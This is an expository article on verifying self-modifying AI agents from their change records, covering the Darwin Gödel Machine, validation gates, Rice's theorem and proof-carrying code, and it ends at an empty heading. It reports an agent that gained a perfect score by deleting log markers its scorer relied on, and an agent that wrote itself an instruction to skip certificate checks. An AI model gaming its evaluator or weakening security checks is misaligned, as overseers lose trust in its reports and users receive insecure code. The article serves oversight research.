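# Verifying properties of self-modifying AI agents from their modification history

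## Self-modifying agents and the records they leave

A self-modifying AI agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out tasks and can change its own code, instructions, stored notes, and sometimes the model's weights. Many such agents run inside a system that records every change. Verification from modification history tries to use that record to establish properties of the version now running, for instance that it will never send money without a person's approval, or that nobody trained it on its test questions.

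In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change would be beneficial. It has remained theoretical. Language models made a less strict form of self-modification practical, because an agent built on one consists largely of ordinary code and English text, and the model can edit both.

### What an agent can change

An agent's harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory around its language model. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan et al., 2026) divides the harness by function into the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop, the tools, the routine that assembles the model's inputs, the memory, the scheduling of sub-agents, and the sandbox with its permissions and logs. An agent that can write to its own files can in principle edit any of these parts. If it can also start a training run, it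 can change the model's weights.

Surveys categorize the parts an agent can change in slightly different ways. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists model, context, tools and architecture, while *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists model, memory, tools and workflow. For verification, it is more useful to divide changes by whether a person can read them. Anyone can compare two versions of a prompt or a source file line by line, but explaining why two sets of weights behave differently may require controlled experiments, as Wei and colleagues point out.

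A readable modification can still be harmful. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives the example of a memory note that first advises the agent to retry with a shorter plan. After some failures, the agent rewrites the note as a rule to ask for confirmation before acting on external accounts. A later edit could just as easily turn this safety rule back into a performance tip.

Ordinary learning within a task is not self-modification. For example, a model may learn a supplier's address in a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends. For a revision to count, Wei and colleagues require the system to store it and load it in a later run. They exclude appending to a log and shortening a long conversation under fixed rules, but learning a reusable procedure or changing the policy for what to remember can count.

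### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system (DGM) in which coding agents edit their own code. DGM starts from a single agent, a frozen language model with one tool for shell commands and one for editing files. The main test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that an agent must fix so that hidden tests pass.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent with score α (the share of tasks it solved) and n working children gets the weight

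w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks but already has nine working children thus has a weight of 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Weak agents stay in play, which is deliberate, since a mediocre version may carry an idea that pays off later.

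A second model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and describes one improvement as a software issue. The parent edits its own code to address the issue, and the edited copy is the child. The child attempts ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, fifty more. A child that solves over 40% of those sixty and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. Finally, the system stores each child that compiles and can still edit a codebase, along with its score and a link to its parent, and discards the rest. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the generated agents, or 41 of 80, met that condition.

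After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost some $22,000, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first. The agents used a model from October 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what is possible now. The record is more interesting, because following the links back from the best agent yields every edit that led to it, and the edits are small and easy to read. One lets the file viewer show a range of lines instead of a whole file. Another checks whether a proposed fix changes anything besides test files and, if it doesn't, has the agent try again, up to three attempts in total.

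### Gates and protected layers

A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change before it takes effect. The DGM's gate for entry into its archive is very permissive. A child must run and be able to edit code, but it need not outscore its parent (the score dropped twice on the way to the best agent), and it isn't tested for safe behavior. Being in the archive is therefore weak evidence of any other property. For an agent in use, the gate that matters is the one for promotion into the runtime that serves later tasks, which Wei and colleagues distinguish from keeping a candidate for further search.

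*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for an agent that rewrites its own operating instructions. A new rule becomes durable only if it passes a validation gate, and the agent has no tool for editing the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases used for replay, or the record of promotions. These components form a protected layer that judges and records the agent's changes. The paper assumes that the agent is not trying to get around this arrangement, and acknowledges that the gate will miss damage to any behaviour that the stored cases don't exercise.

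Builders choose how much to put in the protected layer, and that choice differs between systems. In the DGM, the agent cannot modify the step that writes the improvement instructions, the selection of parents or the maintenance of the archive. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that can edit the instruction step. Its main experiments still fix parent selection and evaluation by hand, though an appendix reports preliminary runs in which the system could also rewrite parent selection. Protecting the evaluator's code does not protect the data it reads. In one DGM experiment, an agent got a perfect score by deleting log markers that the scorer relied on.

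### Notation and a small example

A version is the agent's complete modifiable state at one moment. Write v_0 for the first version and v_n for the current one. A change d_k is a single self-modification, and it turns version v_(k-1) into v_k:

v_k = d_k(v_(k-1)), for k = 1, …, n.

The modification record consists of v_0 and the ordered list d_1, …, d_n, along with any evidence stored with them. When agents branch or copy themselves, as in the DGM, the record is a tree, and a version's lineage is the path from v_0 to that version.

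A complete record must cover everything the agent can edit. Otherwise, v_k can differ from v_(k-1) in ways that d_k does not show. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a system, OurArk, that versions code, prompts, tools, skills, policies, tests and even the mechanisms of evolution as one body. A useful record also names the model and environment, which the agent cannot edit, because any claim about v_n depends on them. When Zhang and colleagues ran their best SWE-bench agent, unaltered, on two other language models, it solved 33.0% of the tasks with one and 59.5% with the other.

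A hypothetical agent pays suppliers' invoices for a small company. It uses a general language model, which it cannot change, to propose payments, and a smaller model, which it can retrain, to read the invoices. The function approve(p) shows payment p to a clerk and returns yes or no, and pay(p) sends the money. In v_0, the harness calls pay in exactly one place, directly after approve has returned yes for the same payment, and the language model has no other route to the bank. Three changes to this agent follow.

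| Change | Part edited | Edit | Evidence stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| d_1 | Configuration | Time to wait for the bank's reply: 30 → 60 seconds | 50 of 50 regression tests pass |
| d_2 | Memory | New note: "Invoices from Marlow Ltd are routine. Keep the approval request short." | 50 of 50 regression tests pass |
| d_3 | Weights | Further training of the invoice reader on 2,000 old invoices | Reads 192 of 200 test invoices correctly, up from 182 |

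The first change adapts an example from *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers. After the edit, the configuration contains only the number 60. Unless something recorded the earlier state, nobody can tell from the configuration that the old value was 30, or even whether there was one.

The second change is a line of English about approval. It cannot remove the approval step in this agent, because the code enforces that step. The same line might remove it in an agent whose prompt merely asked the model to seek approval. Even in this agent, the line could make approval requests so terse that the clerk approves a payment he would otherwise have questioned.

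Real records vary a good deal in what they contain. In the workflow that *Beneath the Surface* (2026) proposes for revising agents, each proposed change leaves its patch, a list of changed files, a report of structural checks, the agent's response and the usage figures. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) would require far more: a signed, append-only log, every intermediate set of weights, and every dataset the system made or selected for itself. At the other end, Gödel Agent modifies itself by monkey patching (replacing functions in a program while it runs), according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Such a change leaves no altered file unless the system writes one.

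### State properties and history properties

A state property, such as "the agent never calls pay without a yes from approve for that payment", depends only on what a version is or does. A history property, such as "none of the 200 test invoices was among the 2,000 training invoices", depends on how the version came about. If two lineages end in exactly the same version, a state property holds for both or neither, but a history property may hold for only one.

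Evidence for a state property can depend on a history property. The 192 correct readings are evidence about v_3's accuracy on new invoices, a state property, only if the test invoices were not in the training set, which is a history property. If they were, v_3 may have done little more than memorize them.

This happened in the DGM, where the prompt for o1 included the private tests for the task that the parent agent had failed. The coding agent never saw those tests while working on the task, but o1 had seen them when it wrote the instruction that shaped the agent's next change. So a claim that nothing with access to the tests influenced these agents would be false, however clean their code looks. Whether the code contains memorised answers is a separate question about the agent's current state, and Zhang and colleagues have evidence that it doesn't. They read logs and edits by hand and found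 no sign of memorisation. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a different coding benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the first agent.

Questions of blame are also questions about history. *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) considers agents that adopt code from one another, and an auditor who wants to know which agent, at which version, first introduced a faulty function. Only one answer is correct, but the auditor's code histories and timestamps may fit several because no one recorded the transfers between agents.

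### Proof and statistical evidence

For v_0 of the payment agent, the argument that it follows the approval rule can be made from the code alone. The code contains a single call to pay, which always comes after a yes from approve, and nothing else can reach the bank. If those premises are true, the agent follows the rule for every possible invoice. Testing the invoice reader gives only an estimate. If it reads 192 of 200 invoices correctly, we can estimate how often it errs on similar invoices, with a margin of error, but no number of passed tests would guarantee that it reads every invoice correctly.

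The DGM is named after the Gödel machine, which required a proof of benefit before each rewrite. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with benchmark scores because, they write, proving that most changes are beneficial on balance is impossible in practice. That seems right for a claim like "this edit makes the agent a better programmer", which depends on the quirks of a language model and on the tasks the agent is given. But a property as narrow as the approval rule may still be provable.

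Statistical evidence can also be more rigorous than a benchmark score. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a gate that issues a certificate for each accepted change and counts it against a fixed error budget. The budget caps the total probability of a wrong acceptance over the whole sequence of changes. Without such a cap, a small risk at each step adds up over a long history.

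### Who wants to know

An operator has to decide whether v_n may keep the access granted to v_0. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that the operator authorises one configuration, but by the next call the agent may have installed a package or altered its own prompt, so the approved identity and scope no longer fit what is running. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) argues that the operator of such a system should ask whether each new capability preserves the safety of the last, instead of judging one version at a time.

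An outside auditor did not build the agent and may not trust the people who did, so evidence the auditor can check independently is more useful than their assurances. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum requirement for this kind of review, which is that a reviewer must be able to identify what changed in each update and why the system accepted it.

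In the formal model of *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), the current agent generates its own modifications, so replacing it with a successor also changes the source of all later modifications. A bad successor does poor work and may also write worse modifications. If the agent also helps decide which modifications to accept, a bad successor may judge the next candidate less well too.

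An inspector could examine only the final version, v_n. In principle that is enough to verify a state property, which depends only on v_n, but in practice the inspector may not know where to look. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the Hyperagents system. Tasks that involved self-signed security certificates led the agent's self-editing part to add a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of evolution on a clean benchmark. Someone testing the final version would have had to think of certificates, whereas someone reading the changes in order would have found the edit that added the instruction. A careful reader of the final prompt could also have found the instruction.

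So the central question is what the modification record adds to an inspection of the current version. The record may be the only source of evidence about history properties. For state properties, it can at most make the inspection easier, and whether it does depends on what someone checked at each change.

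## What a record of changes can establish by itself

A complete modification record determines the version now running. Replay reconstructs that version by applying d_1 to v_0 to get v_1, and so on through d_n to get v_n. This requires each entry to give the same result every time it is applied. "Change the waiting time from 30 to 60 seconds" meets this requirement. "Train the invoice reader further on these 2,000 invoices" may not, because training draws random numbers, and parallel hardware can add rounded numbers in a different order each time, which can change the sum. If the record stores the new weights, replay can copy them instead of repeating the training.

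Language models cause the same difficulty, since asking a model twice to improve a prompt may produce two different prompts. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a runtime called ActiveGraph that stores every model and tool response in an append-only log. On replay, it supplies the stored response instead of calling the model again. The rest of the agent's code must not read the clock or draw its own random numbers. ActiveGraph doesn't enforce this in advance, but a strict replay mode reruns the code, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference.

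In a demonstration with pre-recorded responses, an ActiveGraph agent researched three companies and produced a log of 671 events, including those for 103 model calls. A second run produced the same log byte for byte. Nakajima did not try this on an agent that modifies itself, although a change to the agent's rules would be logged as another event. Replay only reconstructs past events. The agent's next call goes to the live model, and the log does not determine the response.

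An operator can replay the recorded changes and compare the result with the version actually running. If the two differ, the record is wrong or incomplete, or someone has altered the agent without recording the change. If they match, the record could still be false, because different histories can lead to the same version.

### One version, many histories

The payment agent's configuration doesn't show what the waiting time used to be, and a model's weights don't always show what data it was trained on. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no example in common can produce identical model weights. Training moves the weights in small steps, and each step depends on an average over a small batch of examples. Different batches can have almost the same average, so a batch from one dataset can replace a batch from the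 other. In experiments on standard models and datasets, this substitution reproduced each step to within a small error.

An auditor therefore can't in general work out from the weights alone which invoices were in the training set. Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a given example was in the training set by testing whether the model behaves as if it had seen it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a test is not proof, because interpreting a positive result requires knowing how often the test would flag a model that never saw the example. Nobody can measure that rate for a large model without knowing its training set or retraining it many times.

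They do accept three kinds of evidence: planted "canary" data, watermarked training data, and training data extracted from the model. All three can show that someone trained a model on certain data, but the auditor of the payment agent wants to show that the 200 test invoices were not in the training set. Failing to extract the invoices would be weak evidence of that, since a model can learn from an example without being able to reproduce it.

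With a complete and accurate record, the auditor can search the stored data for overlap between the 200 test invoices and the 2,000 training invoices. This takes some care, because exact comparison would miss a second scan of the same invoice. The auditor can do this search only in the record.

Some history properties are harder to establish. "No earlier version was capable of paying without approval" is a claim about the past, but it is also about the behaviour of every version in the record, so it is at least as hard to establish as the same claim about v_n.

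### What the record adds about behaviour

A state property depends only on v_n, so the record can't change whether it holds, but it can make that easier to determine. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, but finding them takes some work. Someone who is given 83 and 97 only has to multiply them to check. Similarly, if an inspector has already established that v_0 follows the approval rule, and the only change since then is to the waiting time, the inspector only has to consider the new waiting time instead of the whole harness.

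Reading the record of changes is not always less work than reading the code. If an agent has rewritten the same 200-line file a thousand times, its record is much longer than its code, and an inspector would probably do better to read the file. Knowing that v_0 was safe also helps little unless the inspector can show that the changes kept the agent safe.

### Why an unchecked record certifies no behaviour

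If nobody has checked the changes and all we have is a complete and accurate list of them, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can determine, for every such list, whether the current version follows the approval rule.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that, for any non-trivial behavioural property, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether the program has that property. This result is known as Rice's theorem. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does for each input, including whether it ever finishes, and not on how the program is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

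No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it follows the approval rule. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program a and input i, whether a eventually halts on i. Given any a and i, we can write a program t that runs a on i and, if that finishes, calls pay without asking anyone. So t breaks the approval rule exactly when a halts on i. A procedure that could judge every such t would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

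Rice's theorem concerns functions from inputs to outputs, whereas agents interact with their environment. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a preprint, applies the theorem to agents by simulating the agent and its environment together. This makes the agent's behaviour a function from a task and some random numbers to a history of the interaction.

The step from programs to records is equally simple. Let D be a procedure that reads any complete record and correctly reports whether the final version has some behavioural property B. Take any program q, and write down this record:

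- v_0 is the payment agent, which follows the approval rule.
- d_1 is "replace v_0 by q".

The final version is q, so D's output for this record is also the answer for q. Since q was arbitrary, D would determine B for every program, which is impossible by Rice's theorem. The argument holds even though someone has proved v_0 safe.

Even if real agents only make small edits, a long series of them can have the same effect as replacing the whole agent at once. In another possible record for the payment agent, every change affects one line. At the start, new.py is an empty file that nothing loads.

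| Change | Edit | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| d_1 | Add `for p in payments_due():` to new.py | Same as v_0 |
| d_2 | Add `    pay(p)` to new.py | Same as v_0 |
| d_3 | Change the startup line from `run("agent.py")` to `run("new.py")` | Pays everything due without asking |

The same method works for any program q. If q has m lines, the first m changes write it into the unused file, and change m + 1 switches it on by editing a file name. Even a procedure limited to records with a safe first version and one-line edits would have to assess every possible q. Behavioural tests after each of the first m changes would give the same results as for v_0.

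Comparing each version with its predecessor does not avoid the problem either. In the preprint *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate that sees the current agent p and a proposed successor q, and must accept q exactly when q scores higher than p. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise scores 0. For a p that scores 0, they construct a q that runs the gate on (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it, so whichever verdict the gate gives is wrong.

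Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they extend it in two ways. A gate that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible, because an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority answer. The task remains impossible even if the gate only has to pick an improvement from a list of proposals, rather than judge each one.

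### What Rice's theorem leaves open

These results rule out a checker that is right about every program, but they still allow one that is right about many programs and declines to answer for the rest. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) includes the same caution against overinterpreting the theorem.

A checker is sound if it never accepts something that lacks the property. For the approval rule, a sound checker could accept only versions that meet the conditions that made v_0 safe: a single call to pay, guarded by approve, and no other route to the bank. The last condition would have to rule out running any code the checker hasn't seen. This checker accepts v_0 but rejects v_2, the version after d_2 in the table, because new.py now contains a second call to pay. Since v_2 is still safe, the rejection is a false alarm, but it stops the agent one step before the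 dangerous edit.

A sound gate rejects some good changes. Moser and colleagues note that a gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. A better gate accepts an update only with a proof of improvement that it can check, but they show that even this gate rejects infinitely many real improvements under their scoring. Proving that q improves on p requires proving that p scores 0, which can mean proving that p runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove every true statement of that kind. An operator may find this acceptable, because the payment agent doesn't need every possible improvement and a rejected change leaves it no worse than before.

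Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but this is little help in practice. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that if a model always halts and its input has L bits, an inspector could try all 2^L inputs. For a one-kilobyte invoice file, or 8,192 bits, that is about 10^2466.

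Melo and colleagues recommend building systems that are easy to verify instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. If a system is built from a few components that provably have a property, using only operations that provably preserve it, then the whole system has the property too. They also describe a filter that checks each of a model's outputs and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless one. The filter guarantees acceptable outputs whatever the model computes, provided that the model and the filter both halt and someone can specify what "acceptable" means. The call to approve in the payment agent works in much the same way, which is why we could establish the rule for v_0 without understanding the language model.

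*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) likewise distinguishes arbitrary programs from those that people design for a specific goal, which avoid the problem posed by Rice's theorem. A self-modifying agent's first version may be simple and carefully designed, but if nothing restricts the changes, v_n could be an arbitrary program.

### Can anyone tell whether a property will persist?

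A June 2026 preprint on the limits of verifying artificial general intelligence makes the stronger claim that even if we know the current version of a self-modifying agent is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. If this were true in general, there would be little point in checking changes.

The preprint represents self-modification as a fixed, computable rule Φ that turns any program x into a successor Φ(x). The successor's behaviour must depend only on the behaviour of x, and not on how someone wrote x. Let P be a behavioural property. The theorem (Theorem 7) assumes the following:

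- The program that never answers any input lacks P, and its successor lacks P as well.
- At least one program has P and loses it under Φ.

Under these conditions, no procedure can determine for every program x whether the change Φ preserves its status, meaning that x and Φ(x) both have P or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to status preservation, which is itself a behavioural property of x. The program that never answers keeps its status and the program that loses P does not, so the property is non-trivial and therefore undecidable.

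This proof is correct. The theorem as stated doesn't cover the approval rule, because a program that never does anything obeys that rule. But the same proof works for any P, as long as Φ preserves the status of some programs and changes the status of others.

The preprint's errors begin in Corollary 4, which draws two conclusions that don't follow. The first is that no algorithm can take a program known to have P and determine whether its successor will have P, which the preprint's own example contradicts. The second is that we can certify a property indefinitely only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing.

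In that example, P is the property of being total, which means returning an answer for every input. The change keeps the program's answer on input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input:

Φ(x)(y) = x(0) if y = 0, and no answer otherwise.

No successor is total, because none of them answers input 1. So if we know that x is total, a procedure that always prints "no" correctly decides whether Φ(x) is total. The theorem still holds, because Φ preserves the status of exactly those programs that are not total, and no procedure can identify all of them. The only difficulty is finding out whether x is total, which the corollary assumes we know.

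A different rule refutes the second conclusion:

Φ(x)(y) = x(y) + 1 if x(0) is not 0, and no answer otherwise.

This rule meets the theorem's conditions. If a program never returns an output, neither does its successor, and the program that always returns 0 is total but its successor is not. Let v_0 be the program that returns 1 for every input. Then v_n always returns n + 1, so every version is total even though the behaviour changes at every step.

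A weaker form of the corollary is true. Suppose a rule turns each program x into a successor that ignores its input, runs x on 0, 1, 2 and so on until x returns 0, and then outputs the number at which that happened. If x is total, its successor is total exactly when x returns 0 on some input. For any program a, let x return 0 on input n if a halts within n steps, and 1 otherwise. This x is always total, but its successor is total exactly when a halts. So no procedure can correctly determine, for every total program, whether its successor under this rule is total.

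Under some rules for self-modification, whether an agent's next version will have a property is undecidable even when we know that the current version has it, while under other rules the question is trivial. That is a good reason to restrict the changes an agent may make, but it doesn't show that an agent has to stop changing before anyone can verify it.

### Whether certificates for single stages add up

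The preprint also claims that certificates for single stages never combine into a certificate of persistence. This is true when each certificate describes only one version. If v_0, v_1 and v_2 each come with a proof that they follow the approval rule, the proof for v_2 is enough to establish that v_2 follows it, but we can't conclude anything about v_3 from all three.

An operator deciding whether to allow a change needs the answer before the change happens. The preprint adds that nobody can redo the certificate at that point, but Φ is computable in its own model, so the operator can produce the successor's text without running it and give that text to a checker. No checker can give a correct answer for every possible successor, but a sound one may decline to answer, in which case the operator can keep the current version.

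Repeated checks can still mislead if they measure the wrong thing. Moser and colleagues give an example with a benchmark of ten tasks and a time limit. The first version of the agent solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes the agent fast enough to score on one more task but unable to solve another, so every update passes a gate that requires a higher benchmark score. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, and the agent can solve only five of the ten tasks.

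The guarantees seem to compose across rounds, but they are guarantees about the benchmark score, which rose at every step and over the whole run. Moser and colleagues instead present this as a failure to compose. It was already wrong at the first update to infer from a higher score that the agent was more capable, and repeated updates made the error larger. A longer time limit would have exposed the error.

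Certificates can together prove a property of every later version when they describe the change as well as the version. In the example where v_0 always returns 1, proving that v_0 is total does not prove that later versions are, because a total program that returns 0 on input 0 has a successor that never returns. But v_0 is total and also does not return 0 on input 0, and Φ preserves this combined property at every change, so by induction every later version has it.

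## Proving that every change keeps a property

Induction can carry a property from an agent's first version to its current one. Let I be a property of versions, and suppose that two things are true:

1. v_0 has I.
2. For every k from 1 to n, if v_(k-1) has I, then v_k has I.

If v_0 has property I and every change preserves it, then v_1 has I because v_0 does, v_2 has I because v_1 does, and so on up to v_n. Such a property is an invariant. If every step has a proof, adding more changes doesn't make the conclusion less certain.

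Rice's theorem does not stand in the way, because the gate can reject any edit that comes without a proof.

### Strengthening the property

Suppose the owner of the payment agent adds a second rule, that the agent must never spend more than 100 a day. In v_0, every approved payment goes to a function called the limiter, the only code that can call pay. The limiter keeps a running total that resets to 0 each day. If the total plus the new amount is at most 100, the limiter updates the total and pays. Otherwise it refuses. v_0 also submits at most one invoice a day and skips any invoice above 80.

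Suppose one edit raises the limiter's cap from 100 to 500, and another makes the agent submit every invoice that is due. Either edit alone keeps the agent within the rule, because with only the higher cap it still pays one invoice of at most 80 a day, and with only the extra invoices the limiter still stops it at 100. With both edits, the agent can break the rule by spending up to 500.

The rule "never spends more than 100 a day" is therefore too weak to serve as the property I. Given only that the previous version satisfied this rule, the gate can't determine whether submitting more invoices is safe, because that depends on why the previous version satisfied it. The usual remedy in mathematics is to prove something stronger. Let I be "the limiter is unchanged and every payment passes through it". This implies the spending rule, since the total starts at 0 and each call to the limiter either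 leaves the total unchanged or raises it to at most 100. The gate can now reject the higher cap immediately, because that edit changes the limiter, and it can accept the extra invoices without calculating how many will arrive.

Comparing the limiter's text before and after an edit is easy. The other half of I is harder to check, because the gate must rule out every other route to the bank, including code the agent might download and run later. A builder can make this easier by giving the bank password only to a separate process that runs the limiter. Edits elsewhere in the agent then can't create a new route, provided the edited code can't read that process's memory or files.

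The stronger property also rules out some safe edits. Lowering the cap to 50 obeys the spending rule but changes the limiter, so the gate rejects it. The owner could replace I with "the cap is at most 100, the rest of the limiter is unchanged, and every payment passes through it". This would allow the lower cap, but the gate must then find the cap in the code and compare it with 100, instead of just comparing two files.

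### What an auditor checks

An auditor who saw none of the changes can repeat the argument from the record. The auditor needs a proof that v_0 has I, a certificate for each change, and a proof that I implies the rule the owner cares about. The auditor has to trust the program that checks these proofs, but not whoever wrote them.

Each certificate must also refer to the versions that actually existed before and after the change. Builders can arrange this with hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's contents. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash. The certificate for d_k then contains the hash of v_(k-1), the hash of v_k and the proof. Here is a record with three certificates, using hashes much shorter than real ones:

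| Certificate | Hash before | Hash after | Proof that the change keeps I |
|---|---|---|---|
| For d_1 | a41f | 7c02 | Valid |
| For d_2 | 7c02 | e95b | Valid |
| For d_3 | d310 | 55aa | Valid |

All three proofs are valid, but the argument fails at d_3. The second certificate ends with version e95b and the third begins with d310, so something changed the agent in between. The third proof shows only that if d310 has property I, 55aa does too. The auditor must also recompute the hashes from the stored versions and compare the last one with the version now running. Otherwise the agent could prove a change safe, alter one more line, and install a version that no certificate describes.

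All the certificates must also be about the same property. If the certificate for d_1 proves that the cap is 100 a day and the one for d_2 assumes that it is 100 per payment, the two can't be combined into one proof.

### Proof-carrying code

The agent is often the natural author of the certificates, since it wrote the changes. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer that receives machine code from a stranger can check such a proof without trusting the sender. A gate that receives a change from an agent is in the same position.

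The computer's owner first publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions under which each is safe. The code's author then sends the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer derives a logical formula, called the verification condition, from the code and checks that the proof establishes it. If it does, the code can run without further checks.

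To build the formula, the computer works backwards through the code. Suppose Q has to be true after the instruction "set x to e". Then Q with e in place of x has to be true before it. At a branch, the computer covers both paths. For the limiter, let t be the running total and a the amount of the next payment. The aim is to show that a call keeps the total at or below 100, which gives this verification condition:

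For all t and a, if t ≤ 100, then
- if t + a ≤ 100, then t + a ≤ 100, and
- if t + a > 100, then t ≤ 100.

The first line covers payments that the limiter allows, and the second covers those it refuses. Both are true. If an edit raises the cap to 500, the first line becomes "if t + a ≤ 500, then t + a ≤ 100". This is false when t is 100 and a is 50, so the agent cannot give a valid proof of it. If an edit lowers the cap to 50, the new condition is true and easy to prove. A proof can therefore justify a safe edit that a file comparison would reject.

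Necula proved that this procedure is sound for his main example, a policy about memory. If the verification condition has a proof, the program reads only from valid memory locations, and any result it returns has the correct type. He tried the method on a hand-optimised assembly program that adds the numbers in a list, and on filters that decide which network packets an application receives.

The method doesn't depend on signatures or on knowing who wrote the code. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check either fails or shows that the altered code also obeys the policy. The altered program may still misbehave in ways the policy doesn't cover. The proof also doesn't show where the code came from, so it can establish a state property of a version but not a history property.

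Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Necula's basic proof checker takes only a couple of pages of code, but proofs about programs with loops need loop invariants, which are statements that remain true on every pass through the loop. He considered finding these the main difficulty in general, and doubted that his way of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size. He suggested having compilers generate proofs as they translate code. He also suggested inserting checks that, like the limiter, run with the program, so that there is less to prove in advance.

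### Code that changes while it runs

Necula's method assumes that the code stays the same once the computer has accepted it. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that writes each new version to disk and restarts, because the running code doesn't change between restarts. It fails for an agent that replaces functions in its running program, as Gödel Agent does.

Hoare logic, the standard system for proving programs correct, rests on the same assumption. Its basic statement is {A} c {B}, which means that if A is true before the command c runs, and c finishes, then B is true afterwards. The command is a fixed piece of text, so the system cannot describe a command that rewrites the next one.

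In 2007, Cai, Shao and Vaynberg published a version of this logic for machine code that treats instructions as ordinary data in memory. The condition A can then include a description of the code itself, for example that the limiter's instructions are at a certain address. Their logic also has a frame rule, which in its usual form is

if {A} c {B}, then {A ∗ R} c {B ∗ R},

where A ∗ R means that A and R are true of separate parts of memory. Suppose c rewrites the part of the agent that chooses invoices, and R is the statement that the limiter's instructions are intact. Whoever proves that c works correctly within its own part of memory gets R afterwards without a separate argument. This is a formal version of the reasoning that an edit outside the limiter leaves the limiter unchanged.

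Cai and colleagues proved their logic sound in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to certify examples that run on ordinary x86 processors or a simulator. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* later presented an analyser, also proved correct, that automatically finds memory-safety properties of machine code, and tried it on several of Cai and colleagues' examples. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen proved the correctness of a compiler that generates machine code while the program is running. His model of the processor includes its instruction cache, which matters because a processor may briefly keep using old instructions after a program has overwritten them.

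These results concern small programs or carefully designed tools. *Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code*, a 2026 student abstract, describes a way to prove arbitrary properties of programs that alter their own code, even parts of individual instructions. It gives one detailed toy example and a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, a program that repairs running software. For an agent's harness, it is probably easier to forbid changes to running code and restart between versions.

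### What happens at the moment of a change

Even when every version obeys the spending rule, the agent may break it on the day of a change. Suppose v_4 has paid 90 by noon, when v_5 replaces it. The limiter's code is the same, but v_5 starts with a total of 0 and pays another 100 in the afternoon. The agent has then spent 190 that day, although neither version spent more than 100.

Engineers face the same problem when they update software without stopping it. Such an update replaces the program and converts the old program's data for the new one. In *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996) defined an update as valid if, after it, the running process is certain to reach, in finite time, a state that the new program could have reached by starting from scratch. They proved that no algorithm can decide for every update whether it is valid, and gave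 conditions that guarantee validity for programs built from procedures.

Validity in this sense doesn't protect the spending rule. The update at noon is valid because v_5 also has a total of 0 when it starts from scratch. The definition ensures that v_5 will behave as it could after starting from scratch, but the rule covers the whole day, including the part when the previous version was running. To protect the rule, the owner can add to I the condition that the stored total is at least the amount paid so far that day. Each certificate must then show that the change carries the total over, which the update at noon doesn't do. Alternatively, the owner can put the limiter and its total in the protected layer, where no change can reset them.

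For some kinds of update, a single proof can cover many changes. *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* (2015) considers updates that add a check and make the program exit if the check finds an error. If the check never finds one, the old and new programs produce the same output and either both finish or both run forever. An operator who adds a check for malformed account numbers to the payment agent could rely on this result, once someone has shown that the edit is of the kind the proof covers.

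### Contracts around model calls

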